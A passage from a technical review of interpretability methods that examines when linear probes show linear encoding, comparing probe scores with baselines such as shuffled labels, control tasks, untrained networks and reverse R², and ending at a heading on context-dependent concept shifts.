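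### When a linear encoding defeats a linear probe

A probe can also score poorly on a factor that the network encodes linearly, so a poor score does not rule out linear encoding. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the activation is the first feature minus the second. This is an exact linear encoding, because switching on the first feature always adds 1 to the activation. With p = 0.05, the possible activation values are as follows.

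| First feature | Second feature | Activation | Best linear estimate of the first | ReLU estimate of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

A steeper slope would make the linear estimate more accurate when only the first feature is on, but even more negative when only the second is on. The activation has variance 2p(1 − p), and its covariance with the first feature is p(1 − p). The best possible R² for a linear estimate is the squared correlation, which is ½ however rare the features are. The ReLU estimate is wrong only when both features are on, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 here and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

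The value ½ reflects the limit given in the section on random features. The R² values of uncorrelated features add up to at most the number of dimensions, so two features in one dimension can average at most ½. For 100,000 independent features in a layer of width 4,096, the average R² of linear readouts is at most about 0.04, even if the network encodes every feature linearly.

A linear classifier can still do well in these cases, because its threshold filters out some of the interference that the ReLU would. In the example, predicting that the first feature is on whenever the activation exceeds ½ gives the wrong answer only when both are on, which happens 0.25% of the time. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100,000 features are active at once, along random directions at width 4,096. Interference then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to a score that should be 0 or 1, so a threshold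 at ½ almost never fails. A low R² for a rare feature is therefore poor evidence against linear encoding, and the failure of a well-trained classifier is stronger evidence.

Guaranteeing success on every combination of active features takes much more width. The first section gave only rough versions of the bounds by Garg and colleagues. For m features with at most k active, and ignoring constants that depend on the permitted error, the bounds are as follows.

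| Decoder | Width that suffices | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | k² · log m | (k² / log k) · log(m/k) |
| Nonlinear decoder | k · log(m/k) | |

The linear upper bound uses random directions in a layer wide enough that any two overlap by less than ε/k. Even if the interference from all k active features adds up in the same direction, the total error stays below ε. Random overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so guarding against this worst case introduces the factor of k². The lower bound also holds for yes/no features when each readout has its own threshold. Thresholds help on typical inputs, but covering every input still requires a width that grows quadratically with k.

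### When a readout is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether an accurate readout reflects a linear encoding. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate, with a surgeon deciding where to cut. The interface only has to decode the patient's intention accurately, and large weights on channels that only cancel noise help it do that. The surgeon needs to know which regions produce the signal, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the same weights.

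Monitoring a neural network resembles the first case. A probe that flags a kind of input is useful if it is accurate on the inputs it will be used on, regardless of why it is accurate. The same is true of reusing the network's activations to classify images, or finding the layer at which a factor first becomes easy to read.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) go further in *Readout Representation* and propose that an activation represents whatever a given readout procedure recovers from it, regardless of what caused the activation. Their definition covers dreams, whose content decoders can partly recover from brain activity even though no external object is present. It also fits their finding that many different activations can represent the same input. In the lower and middle layers of the image network VGG19, they could still reconstruct pictures accurately after adding enough noise to reduce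 the activations' correlation with the originals to 0.3.

Under this definition, an accurate probe establishes a representation, but so does an accurate probe on a layer of random features. The definition suits questions about what information is available. It is less useful for questions about how a network organises that information, which matter to anyone who wants to change one factor without changing the others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that how well a dataset's two classes separate can have little correlation with steering outcomes, and finds that agreement between the difference vectors of individual training pairs predicts those outcomes better.

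## Baselines that a probe score has to beat

Baselines help estimate how often probes succeed without a linear encoding. Researchers replace either the labels or the activations so that only one simple explanation of success remains, then fit the same kind of probe again. If the new score is about as high, that explanation can account for the original score.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the labels across examples and refit the probe on the same activations. The training accuracy shows how much noise the probe can fit. Nothing can predict the shuffled labels of held-out examples, so any probe should score at chance on them. A higher score reveals a mistake in the evaluation, such as test examples that leaked into the training set.

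*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes on 13 language models to sort inputs into three classes according to the state of the available evidence. The probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. This gap rules out chance, but any real relation between inputs and labels could explain it.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar control. A probe that combines activations from many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers with 88% accuracy, and fell to chance with random labels. The paper takes the drop as a sign that the probe reads out information instead of computing the answer. But a probe that computed the answers would also have fallen to chance, because no computation can predict random labels on new examples.

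### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created random labels that a probe can learn. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. To score well on new sentences, a probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

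They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

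A second hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the control accuracy only slightly, to 93.2%. These probes score about the same on the real task, but the larger ones could have reached most of their accuracy by memorising words. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. It has about 46,000 weights to fit them with, and common words make up much of any text.

The other task was to predict which word each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each distinct word always attached to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did little to improve the multilayer probes' selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and the right amount of weight decay helped more.

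Control tasks rule out word memorisation, but they don't rule out a readout built from random features, which also works for new words and could be highly selective.

Later work also questioned what control accuracy measures. Pimentel and colleagues objected that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best model for the control task only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74% on control tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another of the paper's experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can preserve the identity of each word, which is the information the control task requires, and then even a weak probe can learn random tags.

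Controls can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning let it recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the within-position shuffle, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

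### Word embeddings and other inputs

Another baseline keeps the real labels but fits the probe to the network's input, such as pixels or token embeddings, or to word vectors from a simpler model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied this baseline to a result from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who had decoded the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics.

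Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' GloVe vectors. GloVe assigns each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers that summarises which words occur near it in text. Ridge regression on these vectors gave the following R² on held-out names.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B token embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
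| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same layer, reduced to 300 dimensions | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

More than half of the variance that the Llama-2 probe explained could be predicted from the words alone. The last row shows the score from guessing the average coordinates of each place's country, or the average death year for each person's century. A probe can therefore reach a high R² by identifying little more than the right country or century. Within countries, predicted and true latitude correlated at only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe.

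Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles. The article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2-7B reached 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the same items. This comparison favours the article vectors, because Llama-2 must infer from the name which place or person it refers to. Llama-2's median error was still much lower, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

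Two probes can score similarly while using different information. To test for this, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear map could predict from static word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance but lowered R² for the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

Simple baselines also weakened claims about pain and emotion. Other researchers had separated sentences about pain from matched controls in 25 language models, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, but averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. Averaged word vectors also identified which of twelve emotions a story conveyed 41% to 51% of the time, even though the stories never named the emotion. Always guessing the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time.

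If a probe beats the input baseline, a weighted sum of the input is not enough to explain its score. But a wide random layer can let a linear probe compute functions that no weighted sum of the input can, such as XOR, so a probe can beat this baseline even if training contributed nothing.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can isolate the effect of training by probing the same architecture with random weights. Zhang and Bowman did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), using LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives part-of-speech tagging accuracy for the best trained language model, the first layer of an untrained LSTM and a rule that always picks a word's most common tag.

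| Labelled sentences used | Trained | Untrained | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. In support of this, probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained LSTM than from any trained one.

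In recent studies, whether probes on a trained network clearly beat probes on a random one varies with the factor being probed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for probes that separate true from false statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 random reinitialisations on sentiment in 1,000 film reviews. Every layer of BERT beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A larger sample might have separated them, since BERT's advantage grew in the later layers.

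The p-value in these comparisons is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

so 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

A random network that keeps the trained token embeddings is a stricter baseline for the layers above them than a fully randomised one. If researchers randomise everything, each word still has its own fixed vector, but words with similar meanings no longer have similar vectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes the remaining signal in randomised Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models to input embeddings that pass through the random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used a random network with trained embeddings to retest the decoding of places in Pythia-160m, a small model. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers.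 The trained layers did better than the random ones, but most of the signal was already in the embeddings.

### Description length

Zhang and Bowman's results depend heavily on how much data the probe receives. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine all sample sizes in one number. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already knows the activations. The first block of labels costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so the total is

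L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ q

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later labels. A probe that learns from few examples makes the code short.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on control tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags had a shorter code length than the control tags (173 kilobits versus 302), which is a more sensible ranking.

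Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the embeddings. When probes labelled phrases by type, first-layer accuracy was 86% for the trained network and 78% for the random one, while the code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. The code length for the embeddings alone was 1,149 kilobits, so the random layer added very little. Across seven tasks, two layers and two ways of calculating code length, the trained network had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons.

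Description length therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does, but it still measures how easily a probe learns a readout. In the cube from the first section, A has a short code even though its encoding is not linear.

### Shuffled weights and random features

Trained weights also differ from random initial weights in simple statistics, such as overall size. Shuffling the trained weights, as in the XOR experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, rules out these statistics as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out incidental mixing of learned features.

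Randomly rotating the activations is not a useful baseline for a linear probe. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way preserves every score and the length of the weight vector, so even a regularised probe performs exactly as before.

A baseline of random features tests whether width and nonlinearity are enough to produce the probe's score. It passes the input through a layer of random nonlinear units as wide as the layer under study. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, networks trained to output the factors had no advantage over random networks of the same width once they had more than about 100 units. Using pixels as the input shows what a probe can read without any learned vision, while using an earlier layer's activations shows whether the layers in between did more than mix what was already there.

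### Penalty, sample size and width

A baseline can also lose because of how researchers fit it. Ridge regression is a clear example. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the probe's weight along each principal direction of the activations as

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the factor, σ² is the variance along the direction, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Compared with an unpenalised probe, the weight shrinks by a factor of σ²/(σ² + λ/n).

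Suppose λ/n is 0.01 and one direction predicts the factor perfectly. If its variance is 1 in the trained network, the probe keeps 99% of the weight and R² is almost 1. If its variance is 0.001 in the random network, the probe keeps only 9% of the weight and R² falls to 0.17, even though the direction is just as predictive. Random features often have this problem because the nonlinear combinations a readout needs tend to lie along low-variance directions. Rescaling all activations by one constant doesn't help when the variances are uneven.

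The solution is to choose the penalty separately for each set of activations, by cross-validation over a wide range. Barenholtz searched 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 for each representation. But control tasks measure how much a particular probe can memorise, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reasonably reuses the real probe's penalty for its controls.

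Unequal sample sizes cause a similar problem. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, increasing the probe's training data from 1% to 100% raised accuracy on the untrained network by 19 points. If they had used all the data for the trained network and only 1% for the untrained one, most of the gap would have come from the difference in sample size.

The baseline also needs the same width as the activations being probed, since a narrow random layer may lack features that a wide one would have. Barenholtz matched the widths by reducing Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, the width of the GloVe word vectors. R² hardly fell, so width does not explain Llama-2's advantage over GloVe. Expanding the word vectors to 4,096 random features would be a stricter test of nonlinear mixing.

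*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with random directions, which are not fitted to any data. The probes distinguish test prompts from ordinary use with an AUROC of at least 0.7, while the random directions average about 0.5. But reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions average 0.5 whatever the activations contain, even on a random layer where a fitted probe is perfect.

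### What the best baseline cannot show

If a probe on a trained network clearly beats one on an untrained network of the same width, with the same data and a well-chosen penalty for each, training must have made the factor easier to read. It could have done so by adding a fixed vector for the factor, or by creating features that interact with one another and happen to allow a readout. The baseline can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only the two probes' scores.

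If a probe on later layers scores no higher than one on the token embeddings, that doesn't count against linear encoding. The embeddings may already encode the factor linearly, and the later layers may preserve it.

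## How much of the activation a factor accounts for

A probe predicts a factor from the activations. The reverse regression predicts the activations from the factors, and its R² is the share of the activations' variance that the factors account for. This share can be tiny even when the probe is perfect. Kutluozen and colleagues propose reporting both the probe's performance and the reverse regression's R².

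The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The usual score measures how well the network's units predict the neurons, and good models explain about 50% of the variance. Muzellec and Kar also predicted the units from the neurons, and found that neural activity could not predict many of the units in these same models. Predictions between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so the limits of the recordings probably don't explain the asymmetry. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units the neurons predicted best were also better at predicting how well humans and macaques tell objects apart. Kutluozen and colleagues replaced the neurons with known factors of the image.

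### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues start from a strict definition. A network is a "linear world model" of k factors if

h(x) = W·z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z(x) lists the factors, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. W has one column for each factor, μ is a constant vector, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. With σ² = 0.05, for example, the factors account for at least 1/1.05, or 95%, of the total.

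Any set of activations fits this equation for some ε, because least squares always leaves an uncorrelated remainder. The definition therefore constrains the activations only by limiting the size of ε. But a factor can be linearly encoded however large ε is, because other factors may account for any amount of the variance.

A wide layer of random features is usually far from a linear world model, because its activations lie on a surface that curves through many dimensions and most of their variance is unrelated to the factors' linear readout.

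### Reverse R²

Since ε is uncorrelated with the factors, no linear function of them can predict any of it. The best linear prediction of h is Wz + μ, which gives

reverse R² = variance of Wz / (variance of Wz + variance of ε)

with variances added up over all entries of the activation. The ordinary R² of a probe is then the forward R².

The two can differ as much as one likes. Suppose k entries of the activation are the factors themselves, each with variance 1, and M further entries are uncorrelated with the factors and have variance s² each. A probe that reads the first k entries has a forward R² of 1, while

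reverse R² = k / (k + s²M)

For twelve factors this gives the following values.

| Variance of each further entry | Reverse R² at width 768 | Reverse R² at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The further entries may still be functions of the factors. In the cube from the first section, A and B determine the XOR but are uncorrelated with it. The three coordinates have equal variance, so A and B together have a reverse R² of 2/3, compared with 1 on the square. If the XOR coordinate were a tenth as long, the reverse R² would be 2/2.01, or 0.995, and a probe could still read the XOR if there were no noise. In cases like this, reverse R² measures how large the interaction is compared with the effects of the features themselves, which the accuracy of an XOR probe cannot measure.

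A wider activation vector also can't inflate reverse R² through overfitting. With 5,000 examples and pure noise as the target, an unpenalised probe on 768 dimensions has an expected training R² of about 0.15. Predicting the activations from twelve shuffled factors gives an expected training R² of only 0.002, because the reverse regression fits twelve weights and a constant for each entry of the activation vector.

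### The ceiling and spectral concentration

Twelve factors can't account for most of the variance if the activations vary about equally in hundreds of directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore calculate the highest reverse R² that the activations allow. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, and let r be the number of linearly independent factors. Then

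reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The bound holds because the covariance of the activations is the covariance of the predictions plus that of the remainder, so the predictions vary no more than the activations along any direction. The predictions also span at most r dimensions, and no r perpendicular directions contain more variance than the leading r. For a single factor, the share is therefore at most λ₁, the variance along the leading direction, divided by the total variance. If that direction contains 5% of the variance, a factor's share can't exceed 0.05, even if the factor accounts for all the variance along it.

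Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling makes networks with different spectra easier to compare, but it can hide an interaction. In the cube, the ceiling for two factors is 2/3, so A and B reach 100% of it even though neither is linearly encoded. Kutluozen and colleagues report both the ratio and the raw value.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading directions are linear functions of the factors. To calculate it, researchers keep only the r leading principal directions, rescale the activations to have equal variance along each, and compute the reverse R² of the result. Using more than r directions lowers the score for any network, because the rescaling magnifies small noise. For a nearly exact linear world model of three factors, the score exceeds 0.95 with three directions and falls below 0.30 with 64.

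### A simulation with two factors

In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two factors, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, through 256 fixed random cosines and then a small ReLU network. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the factors through a linear readout. Some training runs used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The results at width 1,024 were as follows.

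| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the two leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

About 100 untrained units are enough for a forward R² near 1, but the untrained networks' reverse R² stayed near 0.2 as the networks grew wider. Reverse R² approaches 0 in the formula with M further entries, but it did not in these networks because each additional random unit also varies partly with the factors.

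Storing a factor along a low-variance direction increases the weight-decay penalty. To output a factor with variance 1 from a direction whose standard deviation is 0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10. If the direction's standard deviation is 1, the readout needs a weight of only 1, and the penalty is a hundred times smaller because weight decay penalises the squared weight. Training with weight decay therefore favours activations in which the factors account for most of the variance. The network trained with weight decay was still nonlinear, as its ReLU units switched on in nearly 2,000 different combinations across 2,000 test inputs.

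Other work on regression networks supports this explanation. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found that last-layer activations collapse to as many dimensions as there are targets, but only with regularisation. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same collapse in earlier layers. In a simplified model from *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), regularisation matters because variation that does not change the readout's output does not affect the training error, so only a penalty removes it.

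The adjusted measures distinguished trained from untrained networks less well than raw reverse R² did. The untrained network's two leading directions held 25% of its variance, so the maximum reverse R² was about 0.25, and a value of 0.2 is about four fifths of that. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that at the larger width this measure only partly distinguishes trained from random networks.

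### Positions in drawn scenes

To test pretrained networks, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in both an underwater and a Western style. The twelve factors were the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The main network was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It represents each image as 768 numbers.

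Probes on pretrained DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88 but a reverse R² of only 0.18. With untrained weights, the figures were 0.33 and 0.02. The fixed ridge penalty partly caused the untrained network's low forward score. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised that score to 0.66 and the pretrained one to 0.91, but hardly changed the reverse scores. In the underwater scenes, the pretrained network reached 0.35 of its ceiling and the untrained one 0.05. Averaged over both styles, spectral concentration was 0.26 for the pretrained network and 0.03 for the untrained one.

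Pretraining therefore raised the positions' share of the variance about tenfold, but more than four fifths remained unexplained. Some of the rest could also be linear, because the people's skin colour and the direction they faced varied between scenes but were not among the twelve factors.

A control with raw pixels makes the pretrained network's advantage over untrained networks less impressive. On the images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the forward R² was 0.995 and the reverse R² was 0.17, or 0.42 of the ceiling. By these measures, DINOv3's activations are no closer to a linear world model of the positions than the raw pixels are. The gap between the pretrained and untrained networks exists partly because random layers reduce the share that the positions already account for in the pixels.

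Five other vision transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained versions, by 0.15 to 0.24. Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The positions could therefore be predicted more accurately from the larger models' activations but accounted for less of the variance in them. The untrained version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had a higher forward R² than the trained version (0.95 against 0.93) and a lower reverse R² (0.22 against 0.33). Kutluozen and colleagues exclude ResNet-50 from their counts because its untrained version used uncalibrated normalisation statistics.

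Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, using DINOv3 activations averaged over image patches. For the pretrained network, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the two networks remained about 0.4, which they consider their strongest evidence against the random-feature explanation. However, the transferred predictions had the wrong scale. After the researchers rescaled them using half of the images in the new style, the R² on DINOv3's summary vector was 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Pretraining made little difference for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its cross-style correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the untrained version.

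### Photographs and benchmarks

The same tests on other images gave mixed results. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. The other three datasets in the table are standard benchmarks of simple computer-generated images. Each cell shows the value for pretrained DINOv3-B/16 before the slash and the value for its untrained version after it.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
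|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes, both styles | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The pattern on CelebA resembles the one for drawn scenes. The pretrained networks reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, and the untrained ones reached 0.07 to 0.11. These ranges include results for CLIP and for a second way of summarising DINOv3's activations.

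On the benchmarks, untrained DINOv3 has the higher reverse R². Each benchmark image shows a single object against a plain background, so a few factors, such as position, size and colour, determine most of the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. The untrained network's activations vary mainly along two to four directions, and much of that variation follows the same factors. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a random network that stays close to its input can score highly without having learned anything.

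Reverse R² also depends on how researchers code the factors. On 3D Shapes, pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.56 lower than the untrained version when cyclic factors were coded as pairs of sines and cosines, but 0.08 higher when every factor was a single number. The gap changed sign in two of the six combinations of network and benchmark. A reverse R² is therefore meaningful only for a fully specified set of factors and a specified coding.

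### Linear encoding with a small share of the variance

A factor can be linearly encoded and still account for very little of the variance. For uncorrelated factors, the reverse R² values add up to at most 1, however wide the layer is, whereas the forward values can add up to the layer's width, d. If a layer encodes 100 uncorrelated factors along perpendicular directions of equal variance, each has a reverse R² of at most 0.01, even though each shifts the activation by a fixed vector. With 100,000 uncorrelated features in superposition, the average reverse R² is at most 0.00001.

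Rare factors have an even smaller share. If a yes/no factor is true with probability p and adds the vector v when it is true, it contributes p(1 − p)|v|² of variance. A factor that is true in 1% of inputs therefore contributes about 1/25 as much variance as one with the same encoding vector that is true in half of them. A researcher can raise a rare factor's share by collecting a more balanced dataset.

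Variance is also a poor guide to which factors a network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 yes/no inputs to output an easy feature, which copied one input, and a hard one, the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard feature about 5%, even though the final layer read both linearly. Shifting the activations along the difference between the average activations for a feature's two values reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input and left the other answer unchanged, except when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller shift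 than reversing the easy one.

Part of the gap in the 2024 experiments came from the order of learning. When the networks learned the hard feature first, its share of the variance grew, though the easy feature's share was still larger. Features that were true in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true in half of it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann attribute this to the networks learning the rarer features later, but some of the difference follows directly from the p(1 − p) formula.

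In language models, a few extreme values can dominate the calculation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. This happens because a handful of activation entries become enormous at certain tokens, largely regardless of the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share is 99.9%, a factor that explained half of the remaining variance would have a reverse R² of only 0.0005. Dividing by the ceiling does not help, because the ceiling includes the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token reduces that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. A more general remedy is to remove the direction before calculating the factor's share, as Delisle and Tan do before training sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations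 down into features.

Low-variance directions can matter a lot to a language model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the eight leading directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, which held about 95% of the variance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which held 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still three times the original.

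Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, describe a factor that may account for little of the activation. They fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in sequence and probed for when it had learned about each entity. The probe distinguished the first dataset from the last with about 90% accuracy on entities it had not seen. In plots, the activations for different stages overlapped substantially, but the average activations of the six stages fell in the correct order along a nearly straight line in a two-dimensional projection. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel. A direction can thus be consistent even if individual activations vary much more for other reasons.

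Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem either. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, only two dimensions of the second-to-last layer can affect the two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such an analysis would therefore be mostly noise.

Kutluozen and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They state that a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but not other structure, and that their variance-based measures give too low a score to factors on sparse, low-variance or superposed directions. A factor that the network represents faithfully along a curve also scores low. They also don't expect pretrained networks to be linear world models, since a general-purpose network benefits from representing more than any one set of factors.

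A high reverse R² is therefore better evidence about linear encoding than a low one. If a set of factors reaches 0.99, their interactions and everything else make up only 1% of the variance, so the activations are close to a sum of fixed vectors. Even then, a factor that contributes 0.5% of the variance could interact strongly with the others.

When reverse R² is low, researchers can check whether interactions are responsible by adding products of the factors to the regression. In the cube, adding the product AB raises reverse R² from 2/3 to 1. In a layer that encodes A, B and 98 independent factors along separate directions, adding AB does not change it. The 2024 paper by Lampinen and colleagues used a more general version of this check, predicting the activations from every combination of the four inputs behind the hard feature. When the networks learned both features together, these combinations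 still explained much less variance than the easy feature. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, which means that much of the variance the hard feature seemed to lack was explained by other functions of the same four inputs.

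## Whether a concept shifts the activation the same way in every context

A low reverse R² doesn't show that a factor interacts with anything. A more direct test is to measure how the factor shifts the activation in two different contexts and compare the two vectors. If the network linearly encodes the factor, the vectors are nearly the same.

### Main and interaction components

Take two factors with the values 1 and −1. Let s be the shape of an object (square or circle) and c its colour (red or blue). We can write the activation as

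h = g₀ + s·g_S + c·g_C + sc·g_SC + noise

This is the earlier equation for two features A and B, with the values coded as ±1 instead of 0 and 1. The vector g_S is the main component of shape, and g_C is that of colour. Since sc is −1 exactly when the XOR is true, g_SC is the interaction component. To find it, average the four class means with the signs of sc:

g_SC = ¼ · (red square − blue square − red circle + blue circle)

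Now subtract the average circle from the average square, once among red objects and once among blue ones. The terms g₀ and g_C cancel, which leaves

u_red = 2(g_S + g_SC)
u_blue = 2(g_S − g_SC)

The two difference vectors are equal only if g_SC is zero.

### The abstraction score

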